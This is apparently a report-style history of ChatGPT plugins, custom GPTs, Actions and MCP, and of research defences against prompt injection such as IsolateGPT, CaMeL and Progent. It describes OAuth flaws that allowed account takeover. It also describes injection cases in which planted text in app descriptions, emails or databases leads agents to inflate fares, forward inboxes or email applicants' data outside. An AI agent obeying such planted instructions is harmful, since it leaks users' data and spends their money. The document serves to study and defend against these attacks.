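Salt Labs, the research team at Salt Security, examined how plugins connected to users' accounts and found three kinds of flaw. It found the first, in ChatGPT itself, on 25 June 2023 and reported it to OpenAI on 10 July. It reported the other two to plugin developers in September. Salt Labs published its findings on 13 March 2024, after the companies had fixed the flaws, in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024).

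OpenAI's flaw was in how ChatGPT installed plugins that required sign-in. At the end of the process, the plugin's website sent a code to ChatGPT through the user's browser, and ChatGPT installed the plugin. ChatGPT should have checked that the same user had started the installation. In the standard OAuth check, the host creates a random value at the start and accepts a code only if that value comes back with it. ChatGPT's value was not random, and an attacker could guess it.

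An attacker could have prepared a link that installed a malicious plugin when a ChatGPT user clicked on it. The user would not have had to approve the plugin, which might then have received the user's messages, including any passwords in them. OpenAI's plugin store was based on the assumption that users installed plugins on purpose.

Yaniv Balmas, the head of research at Salt Labs, told TechTarget (*Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*) that OpenAI had fixed the guessable value. Carmel's report and SecurityWeek both describe a link that the victim had to open, although the TechTarget article suggests that the attack might have worked without a click.

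The second flaw was in the sign-in service of PluginLab, a company that made software for building plugins. The service issued codes for users' accounts without properly checking who was requesting them. An attacker could have taken over a user's plugin account without the user clicking anything. The flaw affected dozens of plugins, but Salt Labs did not say how many people used them.

Carmel demonstrated the problem using AskTheCode, a plugin that answered questions about code on GitHub. AskTheCode created a separate account for each user and stored the user's GitHub access there. Anyone who got into that account could read the user's private code, even if the user's ChatGPT and GitHub accounts were well protected. The mistake was in PluginLab's sign-in system, which AskTheCode's developer relied on.

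PluginLab fixed the flaw and told its customers that its investigation had found no compromised user data. The flaw had spread through plugins' shared reliance on PluginLab's service, so a single fix protected all of them.

In the third case, several developers had independently made a similar mistake. Their plugins did not properly check where they were sending the sign-in code, so an attacker could have received it if the user clicked on a prepared link. Carmel used Charts by Kesem AI as the example, and Kesem AI corrected it. Some other plugins checked the website but not the exact address on it. This was not enough, because all plugins received their codes through ChatGPT's website, where an attacker's plugin could also have an address.

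These mistakes were the developers' responsibility, but Carmel thought OpenAI could have helped prevent them. Its documentation explained how to set up sign-in but did not emphasise the security checks, and Carmel asked the company to add a warning about the address check. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, told TechTarget that the address problem was real but well known. He said he expected such flaws when developers adopted a new technology. OpenAI did not respond to TechTarget's request for comment.

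Salt Security (2024) found no evidence that attackers had used any of the flaws. Balmas called such attacks "very theoretical" at the time, though he expected attackers to catch up. The findings are strong evidence that the sign-in controls did not work as intended, but they do not show that anyone lost data.

### The end of the first plugin programme

OpenAI was already replacing plugins when Salt Labs published its report. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could build and share. It also removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen, according to Gizmodo. Logan Kilpatrick, then OpenAI's head of developer relations, told a worried developer that plugins were not going away "yet". He expected most people to move to GPTs once the store for them opened.

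According to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them from 19 March 2024. They could continue existing conversations until 9 April.

According to KnowTechie, OpenAI said it had used feedback from plugin users to create GPTs and was ending the plugin test because users and builders had adopted GPTs. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPTs now had all the features of plugins and many improvements users had asked for. OpenAI did not mention security in either explanation.

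Demand had seemed weak for some time. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, noted in June 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them. Willison himself used OpenAI's browser and code interpreter every day, but none of the plugins from outside developers had become part of his routine. He also agreed with Rickard that a few clicks on a website were often easier than using a plugin in a chat.

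GPTs could still connect to outside services through Actions, which OpenAI's documentation described as building on plugins. Carmel considered GPTs much safer than plugins, partly because ChatGPT now warned users when it sent data to another company. But Salt Labs had already found vulnerabilities in GPTs, and Balmas told TechTarget that their impact was very similar to that of the plugin vulnerabilities.

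## Custom GPTs and Actions, 2023–2026

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for one purpose, such as planning meals or answering questions about a company's holiday rules. Its builder writes instructions, uploads reference files and chooses built-in features such as web search or image generation, all without programming. The builder can also add an Action, which connects the GPT to an outside service's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. Actions kept much of the plugin mechanism, and when OpenAI announced GPTs, it said developers could define Actions with an existing plugin's manifest.

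OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* describes an Action as having a sign-in method and a schema. The service may require no sign-in, a secret key that the builder supplies, or OAuth access to the user's own account. The schema uses the same OpenAPI format as the 2023 plugins, and the model chooses an operation from it in the same way.

### When ChatGPT had to ask

In 2023, OpenAI left plugin developers to build a confirmation step. With Actions, ChatGPT showed the approval prompt itself. The "consequential" flag in the schema determined whether the user could switch the prompt off. The table is based on the rules in OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*.

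| Developer's setting | GET request, which normally fetches data | Any other request |
|---|---|---|
| True | ChatGPT asks every time | ChatGPT asks every time |
| False | The prompt has an "always allow" button | The prompt has an "always allow" button |
| No setting | The prompt has an "always allow" button | ChatGPT asks every time |

Suppose a travel GPT has an Action that looks up the weather, and a user asks whether it will rain in Lisbon. The model writes a call containing the city's name. The lookup is a GET request and the developer has not set the flag, so ChatGPT asks for permission and offers the button. If the user clicks it, later lookups run without a prompt. Little can go wrong, since the weather service learns only which city the user asked about.

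The user then asks the GPT to book a hotel room and pay for it, which is OpenAI's example of a consequential action. The booking uses POST, so by default ChatGPT asks every time and doesn't offer the button. A developer can bring the button back by setting the flag to false, and the production notes make no exception for payments. A user who clicks the button for one booking could then find that the GPT has paid for another without asking.

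Developers had an ordinary reason to set the flag to false. In the forum thread *API permissions asked every time for GPT action*, the builder of a news GPT complained that "Allow this?" appeared at every call and made for a poor user experience. Another participant recommended setting the flag to false. That was sensible for a news feed, and for searches that use POST, as Kayak's flight search did. The default protected users if a developer forgot to set the flag, but it didn't stop a dishonest developer from setting it to false.

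It also gave the "always allow" button by default to Actions that fetched private email with a GET request, although the email theft that Willison described in 2023 had begun with that kind of read action.

### Who could publish a GPT

Users had created more than 3 million GPTs by the time the GPT Store opened in January 2024, two months after GPTs launched, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. Many were never meant for the public, but the largely manual review used in 2023 could hardly have handled even a small share of them. OpenAI combined automated and human review and let users report GPTs.

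Builders no longer had to get through a developer waitlist, but they had to verify a name or a website to appear in the store. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* explains that people with personal accounts can do this through their billing details or by proving that they own a domain. Verification gives users some idea of who built a GPT, but it doesn't show what the service behind an Action does with their data.

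Builders could also avoid the store altogether:

| | Who could use it | Checks before use | Privacy policy for Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved plugin, 2023 | At most 15 people with developer access | None by reviewers | Legal page in the manifest |
| Private GPT | The builder and, in company workspaces, invited colleagues | No store review | Optional |
| GPT shared by link | Anyone with the link | No store listing; automatic checks possible under the 2026 rules | Required |
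| GPT in the store | Any user with access to the store | Verified profile, automated and human review | Required |

The third row was the largest gap. OpenAI had limited how many people could use an unapproved plugin, but a link to a GPT could spread to any number of people who had no reason to know that it wasn't in the store. A GPT that failed the automatic checks could still run privately, which seems reasonable when only the builder is at risk.

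Builders could edit a published GPT and apply the changes to the live version with an "Update" button. Even if OpenAI checked every edit, an outside service that the GPT used could change its behaviour without an edit to the GPT. OpenAI tells users in *GPTs in ChatGPT* that it does not audit or control how such services use or store their data.

Companies could set stricter limits that, unlike the consequential flag, did not depend on the builder's honesty. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, workspace owners could restrict Actions to a list of approved domains, and an empty list blocked all Actions. This restriction covered only GPTs created in that workspace. Companies could allow all GPTs from outside the workspace, only those an owner had approved, or none.

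### Twenty-six ways to attack

Tao, Cheng and colleagues listed 26 potential attack vectors against custom GPTs and validated 19 of them fully or partly in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, which they presented at FSE, a software engineering conference, in June 2025. The same totals appear in their preprint, *Opening A Pandora's Box* (2024). They wrote the preprint before the GPT Store opened, so the study describes the platform in its first weeks and cannot show how many malicious GPTs the store's review later caught.

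The researchers identified five channels through which a GPT and its user exchange data: conversation, files, the network, commands run in the code interpreter, and sign-in to outside accounts. They then used a standard checklist called STRIDE to search these channels for six kinds of threat: false identities, data tampering, untraceable actions, leaks, overloading a service, and gaining more access than intended.

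They sorted the attacks into three threat models, according to who was malicious:

- **A malicious GPT and an honest user.** A GPT that corrects tax forms might change the user's social security number and send a copy of the form to its builder.
- **An honest GPT and a malicious user.** The user might extract the builder's instructions and files, or use what they learn to set a trap for other users of the same GPT.
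- **A malicious GPT and a malicious user.** The two might use the platform to distribute malware or dangerous information, in which case the victims could be people who never used ChatGPT.

"Validated" meant that the researchers had made an attack work in a real-world setting, sometimes with a GPT they had built themselves. They called a validation partial if some step was hard to test or might have affected OpenAI's live system. They considered the other seven vectors possible in theory but did not try them, to avoid affecting that system. The researchers did obtain instructions and files from public GPTs and found some that gave out harmful content, but the number 19 is not a count of attacks on users.

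The study names only 15 types of attack, and apparently reaches its total of 26 by counting a type again for each threat model in which it can occur. The types differ greatly in severity. One is identifying the sandbox's operating system, and another is breaking out of the sandbox, which would require an unknown flaw in Python or Linux.

When a GPT used an Action, ChatGPT showed users only the domain being contacted, so they could not tell a harmless page from a hostile one on the same trusted site. ChatGPT also told users that a GPT's builder could not view their chats. The researchers disputed this because a malicious GPT could copy private data out of the conversation. They recommended showing users the full request and adding permissions that let them decide what a GPT could do in their outside accounts. The consequential flag had left part of that decision to the developer.

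### What Actions collected

For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) collected 119,274 GPTs and their 4,592 different Actions in May 2024. OpenAI offered no way to download its catalogue, so they found most of the GPTs through third-party lists. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had Actions. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the data each Action requested into 145 types, and it was about 92% accurate on a sample checked by hand.

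Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five items of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1% included one that collected security credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. Most of these cases involved API keys, and only 0.7% of the GPTs had an Action that asked for passwords. One of them, a task manager called Cax TaskPal, asked for the user's name and password. The stated reason was OAuth, a protocol designed to let users grant access without sharing a password.

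Actions within the same GPT also shared one context window, the text that the model processes together. A recipe GPT called Healthy Chef had one Action for finding recipes and another for advertising. When the researchers tried it, the recipe service received the ingredients and dietary preferences it needed, while the advertising service received the whole request, including health information. About one in eleven GPTs with Actions had more than one Action. The GPT's interface did not show users which Actions it contained, so they could not know whose privacy policy to read.

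OpenAI required Actions to have a privacy policy, but this evidently did not ensure that the policy described the Action. Of the Actions that shared a policy with at least three others, 27% linked to an empty one and 5.3% to OpenAI's own. Only 5.8% of Actions had a policy that covered all the data they collected, and some of the examples that Wu and colleagues give did so only in vague terms. Their automated comparison was about 87% accurate, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the errors are too few to overturn the result.

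*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 GPTs. Of the 1,568 that connected to outside services, 738 (47%) collected users' queries. Wu's group had found almost the same share, 46.5%, for GPTs whose Actions collected search queries. A search service can't work without a query, so collecting one is not necessarily a privacy problem. Wei and colleagues identified only eight cases of a GPT collecting personal data, such as an email address, that it did not need for its stated purpose.

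Both studies relied largely on the data requests in the Actions' schemas and could not show whether a service kept, sold or deleted the data after answering. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI is closing the system they measured.

### The retirement of custom GPTs

By August 2026, according to OpenAI, people with personal accounts could no longer create or publish GPTs, though they could still use existing ones. In September, the company announced that it would retire custom GPTs and help their creators move to plugins, a new type of package that has only its name in common with the 2023 plugins. Pickaxe, a company that sells a competing tool, reported that affected Enterprise workspaces would be unable to create GPTs from 25 September. But OpenAI made the change on 26 October, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

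OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement of custom GPTs for 11 December 2026. The date is 11 February 2027 for workspaces that OpenAI has granted a deferral and for those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. FedRAMP workspaces can also still create GPTs. The retirement covers all ChatGPT plans, but access to the migration tool varies, so OpenAI tells users to follow the notice for their own account. A GPT's creator or a workspace administrator can migrate the GPT if they have access to the tool, and the original then becomes read-only.

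When a GPT is migrated to a plugin, its instructions can become a skill and its uploaded files can become the plugin's reference files, according to *What Are ChatGPT Plugins and How Do They Work?*, a guide from the video software company Visla. These are fairly simple to move because they are text or documents that the model reads. Apps that users have connected to the GPT can move too.

Actions cannot be moved to plugins, because the two connect to outside services differently. An Action consists of an OpenAPI schema and sign-in settings that tell ChatGPT how to call an existing API. A plugin instead uses an app or a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets ChatGPT discover and call tools. If no suitable app exists, someone has to build an MCP server in front of the old API and set up sign-in again. OpenAI requires remote servers to have a stable,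 public web address with an encrypted connection.

The consequential flag is part of the old schema, and an app in a plugin has its own approval settings, so builders cannot rely on the flag to preserve their approval rules in the replacement. OpenAI advises builders to set up and test the new connection before they rely on the plugin. Otherwise, the new plugin could include the travel GPT's instruction to check the weather but lack the tool for doing so.

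## Designs that isolate tools from one another, 2024–2026

ChatGPT's first plugins shared one model and one conversation, so text on a web page could trigger a mailbox search. From 2024, researchers proposed systems that would contain such failures even if an attacker fully controlled one model's output. These systems change which text each model receives, or what ordinary software checks before a tool runs.

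### One model per app

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, who had studied the plugin store in 2023, helped design one of the earliest of these systems. Their group called it SecGPT in March 2024 and later renamed it IsolateGPT. The idea came from web browsers such as Chrome, which runs websites in separate processes to limit what one site can do to another (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, *IsolateGPT*, 2024).

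IsolateGPT runs each app in its own compartment, called a spoke, with a separate model instance and memory. A central hub receives the user's requests, selects the app to handle each one and carries messages between spokes. Ordinary programs with fixed rules send and receive these messages, so text that manipulates an app's model can't open a direct route to another app.

Suppose a user asks for an email to John Doe with the annual report from a cloud drive attached. The request then passes through these steps:

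1. The hub's planner, a language model, reads the request and the descriptions of the available apps. It picks the email app and notes that the drive app may have to help.
2. The hub starts the email app's spoke and, with the user's permission, passes on the request and any stored data the app needs.
3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file. It doesn't know which other apps the user has, so its spoke asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file.
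4. The hub replies with the required format and a temporary identifier for the app that will do the work. The email spoke fills in the request, and the hub forwards it to the drive app.
5. The drive app's spoke checks the format, uses its own model to find the report and returns it through the hub.
6. The email app attaches the report and asks the user before sending the message.

The user has to consent when the email app asks for help, when its request goes to the drive app and when the reply comes back. Users can consent once, for a session or permanently, but they can't consent permanently to irreversible actions such as sending mail. If an app asks for help that wasn't in the hub's plan, the approval prompt includes a warning. The hub makes its plan before the app runs, so a hostile email has little chance to influence it.

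The researchers built two ride-hailing apps to demonstrate the effect of isolation. The first app's description included an instruction for the model to add $10 to the second app's fares. According to the group's earlier poster, *SECGPT* by Wu, Roesner and colleagues, a system without isolation raised the second app's fare from $51.80 to $61.80 and booked the first app's ride for $57. With isolation, the instruction did not reach the model that handled the second app's fare, and the system booked the cheaper ride.

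In a larger test, the researchers ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on VanillaGPT, a similar system without isolation. They took most of the attacks from an existing benchmark and added 544 in which an app tries to steal data from the system's memory. Both systems used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached an approval prompt, and all of those prompts carried a warning.

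Wu and colleagues assumed that users would refuse when warned, but did not test this with real users. Someone who approved everything could have let through up to 7.6% of the attacks. IsolateGPT also doesn't protect an app from the content it reads. A malicious email can still take over the email app's model and misuse whatever that app can reach, although reaching the drive requires the user's consent.

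To measure the cost, the researchers ran 103 ordinary queries on both systems. The table gives the average time per query.

| Test task | Queries | Without isolation | With isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One app types a given string | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Up to 13 apps each type one letter of a string | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps answer questions about linked data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |
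| The model extracts data from an email without apps | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |

Both systems got every final answer right in the first two tasks and 95% in the third. The researchers stress that isolation added less than 30% to the time for three-quarters of the queries, but the average time roughly doubled when several apps took part. The test approved all prompts automatically, so these figures exclude the time a person would need to read them. On a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

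The researchers had not optimised the prototype, which restarted every spoke for each query. Current models are also much faster than the GPT-4 of 2023, so the times in the table are out of date. The design still requires extra planning, because the hub and each spoke must make their own plans.

### CaMeL: planning without reading the data

Separating apps does little to protect the request to book the meeting in Dana's email, because the mail app must still pass details from the email to the calendar app. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in 2025 to address this problem.

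CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison published in April 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and plans which tools to use, but never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap that the CaMeL researchers found in this design. An attacker can't change the plan, but can still trick the quarantined model into extracting the wrong email address, and the system then sends a document there.

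In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from another inherits its labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call based on its arguments and their labels.

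For the meeting request, the calendar tool's policy might accept only guests whose addresses are already in the user's contacts. Willison describes a similar rule that emails go only to trusted recipients.

| Step in the plan | What the interpreter records | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch Dana's latest email | The text came from the mail tool and is untrusted | Allows it, because it only reads |
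| Have the quarantined model extract the time and the guest's address | Both values derive from the email, so both are untrusted | Nothing to check, because this model has no tools |
| Create the calendar event | The time and address keep their labels | Allows a guest from the contacts; refuses anyone else or asks the user |

If the email contains an instruction to forward other messages, none are forwarded, because the plan has no such step and the model that reads the email can't add one. If the email replaces Dana's address with a stranger's, the first two steps run as before. The interpreter then blocks the creation of the event, because the address comes from untrusted text and isn't in the contacts.

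The label for permitted readers can help prevent a different leak. If the event's notes included a passage from a confidential email, a policy could block the call because the guest is not permitted to read that passage.

This protection depends on what the policy checks. The policy in the table checks only the guests, so it would let a false meeting time through. It would also block a legitimate booking if Dana proposed a meeting with a new client, unless the user approved the client's address.

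Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't rely on more AI. Filters and training only lower the odds that an attack works, and he argued that in security "99% is a failing grade". CaMeL's rule about guests gives the same result however the email is worded.

### Attack tests and the gap between agents

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, Slack, banking and travel tasks in which attackers can plant text in tool results. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted it to systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents, such as one for mail and one for the calendar. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration.

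| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL made a large difference for the two older models near the top of the table, while the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted nearly all the attacks without it. These results don't show that better models will make such designs unnecessary, because the attacks were fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity. In an earlier large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods found weaknesses in every leading model tested.

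All the attacks that still succeeded in the third column exploited the same gap. In a separate demonstration with GPT-5.2, the coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarised and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the third treated everything in its instructions as trusted, including text an attacker had planted in the database. It planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

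The researchers also proved that this weakness is general. Suppose agents can call one another, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and an agent can put a tool's result into its instructions to another agent. Then some user request will lead an agent to put untrusted data into its instructions to a second agent, whose plan will depend on that data. Protecting every agent separately can't rule this out.

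One design splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which that model can't see. The interpreter blocks any call in which the instruction depends on a tool's output.

Even then, if a plan includes two possible next steps, untrusted data can determine which one runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also shows that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes loses track of a value's origin, and the extended version inherits this flaw. The guarantee therefore holds for the design, but the current code does not fully enforce it.

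### Written rules for tool calls

An agent's model normally reads each tool result before deciding what to do next. CaMeL replaces this loop, while Progent keeps it and adds a check between the agent and its tools. Each rule in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so a language model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. These rules give the agent more power, so they take effect only after approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow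 posting only to that recipient, a change that needs no approval.

One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent may try to obey, but no rule allows it to send email. The attacker may also fool the model that writes the rules, but a program called a solver compares the old and new rules by formal logic and detects that the change would add a permission. Whoever approves such changes must then decide whether to allow it. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates in their AgentDojo tests needed approval. Progent can also approve or reject all such changes automatically, but automatic approval would remove this protection.

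Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Those tests largely used fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used attacks that improved in response to earlier failures. Against GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, these attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. Progent still gave substantial protection, but the original 1.0% was too low an estimate of how often determined attackers would succeed.

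A rule on arguments is also less precise than CaMeL's labels. The example Slack rule fixes the recipient but allows any message, so a malicious email could still put false information into the summary.

*NOMOS* (2026) takes its rules from an organisation's written policy documents and checks those rules for defects before they run. Unlike Progent, it calls no model while the agent works, so a hostile email can't mislead a model that writes the rules. But an organisation's general policy can't be as narrow as rules written for one task. A company that lets its staff email customers would presumably have to let its agents do so too, even during tasks that require no email.

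### Confining MCP servers

Progent and CaMeL control which requests reach a tool, but they don't restrict the tool's own code. A malicious MCP server could answer a permitted request correctly and also copy files from the computer it runs on. IsolateGPT partly addresses this risk by limiting the system calls an app can make and letting it contact only its own internet domain.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer. The server could write only to designated folders and contact only approved addresses, and it would inherit no passwords or other secrets from the host computer. Limits on memory, processing and disk space would prevent a faulty or hostile server from using up the computer's resources.

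There is little evidence of how many attacks these requirements would stop or how many useful servers they would break. A mail server, for instance, needs both private data and a network connection, so a container that lets it work also leaves a way for that data to leak.

Researchers have run real MCP servers in containers to test agents safely. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, a 2026 paper on how agents use their permissions, describes a sandbox with ten servers, including ones for email, Notion, local files and Git version control. The sandbox maps the folders each server needs into the container and records the requests the server sends to outside services. This shows that existing servers can run in such a container, but the records don't protect anyone's data in everyday use.

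### Lost tasks and policies that somebody must write

The main objection to all these designs is that they make assistants less useful. The problem is clearest in CaMeL, which must plan before it has read anything. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this limitation caused most of its failed tasks. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it discovers it needs one, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. In some tests, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution.

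How much this costs depends on the model and the test:

- On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. The loss was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Protecting messages between agents cost another 3.2 points on average, and less than one point for those two models.
- On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. With the policies on, it stopped every attack.
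- In a test of an adapted version on all of AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59, though at least 20 attacks got past it.

The first result leaves out the effect of security policies, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without them. Their figures measure the loss from planning in advance, and the banking test suggests that policies can add about as much again. The other two results come from researchers who were presenting competing systems. Results also depend heavily on details of the set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, had to add a description of each tool's output format, because CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's results before the tool has run.

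SecureClaw's test also recorded 195 completed tasks out of 629 under attack, but AgentDojo is a poor measure of task completion under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows a case in which the attack text replaces the bill the user wants to pay, so no defence could have completed the task.

Ma and colleagues compared ten defences across five small or inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in completion of ordinary tasks on four of the five models. Progent reduced completion by at most seven percentage points. Progent therefore suits researchers who want strong protection with little loss of function, while CaMeL remains the better choice where a single successful attack would be very expensive.

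Some of the tasks that isolation prevents are risky to allow. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify an action, such as paying a particular bill, from those that leave the action to outside text, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases for the second kind, well above the rates for more specific requests. A planner that can't see the to-do list can't complete such a task, but an agent that obeys the list lets anyone who can edit it control the agent's tools.

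Some researchers consider added security worth limiting what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations, whose designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". That limit is reasonable for an assistant that books meetings, but less so for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which people use because they can ask it for almost anything.

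Others have tried to recover some of the lost flexibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes a program with many branches in advance, and a quarantined model inspects each screenshot to help choose which branch to follow. The added branches let the agent react to what it finds, but they also give a hostile page more ways to steer it.

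The second part of the objection is that users have to write and maintain policies, and that frequent approval prompts can wear them down, as the CaMeL researchers acknowledge. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, wrote that he struggles with such policies. The data also needs labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, had to infer labels for AgentDojo's data because the benchmark had none. A company would have to do the same for its mailboxes and files.

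Progent and NOMOS generate rules automatically, from the user's task or from existing documents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a CaMeL plan before any tool runs. If a plan takes Bob's address from untrusted messages and then writes to that address, the system can reject the plan, explain the violation to the planner and request a better plan. It can also derive rules from a request in plain language. Generated rules may still be wrong, so someone has to check them.

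The evidence on approval prompts is better. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares agents that track where data came from with an agent that doesn't, under rules strict enough to stop every attack. Tracking cut human interventions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without reducing the number of tasks completed. For example, an agent that has recorded that an address came from the user can use it without asking for approval. However, the test assumed that people would refuse every harmful request, and tired users may not.

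### From prototypes to products

All these results come from prototypes and benchmarks, and they don't establish that ChatGPT or any other widely used assistant runs IsolateGPT, CaMeL or Progent. But developers can try some of the designs. Wu and colleagues released IsolateGPT's code and worked with LlamaIndex, a company that makes an open-source framework for language-model applications, to offer it as a ready-made package. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain, another such framework, and to OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

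Some products have controls similar to parts of these designs. IsolateGPT's rule that users must confirm irreversible actions follows ChatGPT's practice with Actions. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can run commands in operating-system sandboxes. OpenAI's parameter constraints, like Progent's rules, limit the arguments of a tool call. Such a limit can keep a stranger off Dana's guest list if somebody has listed the permitted guests, but it does not record whether an address came from the user or from the email.

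## The Model Context Protocol and developer access to ChatGPT, 2024–2026

All of these designs need a way for the host to find and call tools. In 2024, each AI company had its own method, so a developer who wanted to offer a calendar to several assistants had to build a separate connection for each one. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented MCP as an open standard that would replace these connections with a single one. Willison's *25th November 2024* (2024) described the release on the day it appeared.

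OpenAI adopted its competitor's standard the following year, and ChatGPT's apps now depend on it. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP programming kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of that month's revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Hosts, clients and servers

An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host, such as ChatGPT or Claude Desktop, creates a dedicated client for each server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains that the host then combines the tools from all its servers into one list for the model. Despite the separate connections, the model still sees every server's descriptions together, as it did with the 2023 plugins.

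When a user connects a calendar server, the client requests a list of its tools and later passes the model's calls to it, much as ChatGPT did with plugins. Since July 2026, each request has carried all the information needed to process it, so the server doesn't have to keep information from earlier ones. The server can also specify how long the host may reuse the list of tools, for example five minutes.

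A server can change its list of tools at any time and notify clients that ask for such notices. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, lets the list depend on the user's permissions but forbids it to vary between connections. Two servers may offer tools with the same name, such as "search", so the specification recommends that hosts add a prefix to tell them apart. It warns against using the name a server gives itself as the prefix, because another server may have the same name.

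The server may run on the user's own computer or somewhere else, which changes what a faulty or malicious one can reach.

| | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the user's computer, where the host starts it | On the operator's infrastructure |
| How messages travel | Directly between two programs | Over the internet or a company network |
| Usual number of clients | One | Many |
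| Where credentials come from | The settings of the computer or program | Usually an OAuth sign-in |
| What a malicious server could reach | Files and programs open to the user's account, unless a sandbox confines it | Data the host sends it and accounts the user connects |

Anthropic's first version of the protocol supported local servers in Claude Desktop, with support for remote servers planned. ChatGPT connects only to remote servers. A company that wants to keep its server off the public internet can use OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel. A program inside the company's network opens an outgoing connection to OpenAI and forwards requests to the server. The tunnel only carries messages, so the company's own systems still have to control who can do what.

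### Signing in to a server

MCP makes sign-in optional, since a server with public weather data may not need it. For remote servers that do, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies a form of OAuth. When a user connects the calendar server, it works roughly as follows:

1. The client contacts the server without an access token. The server refuses the request and directs the client to a file that names its authorization server, the service that handles sign-in. It should also state which scopes the request needs.
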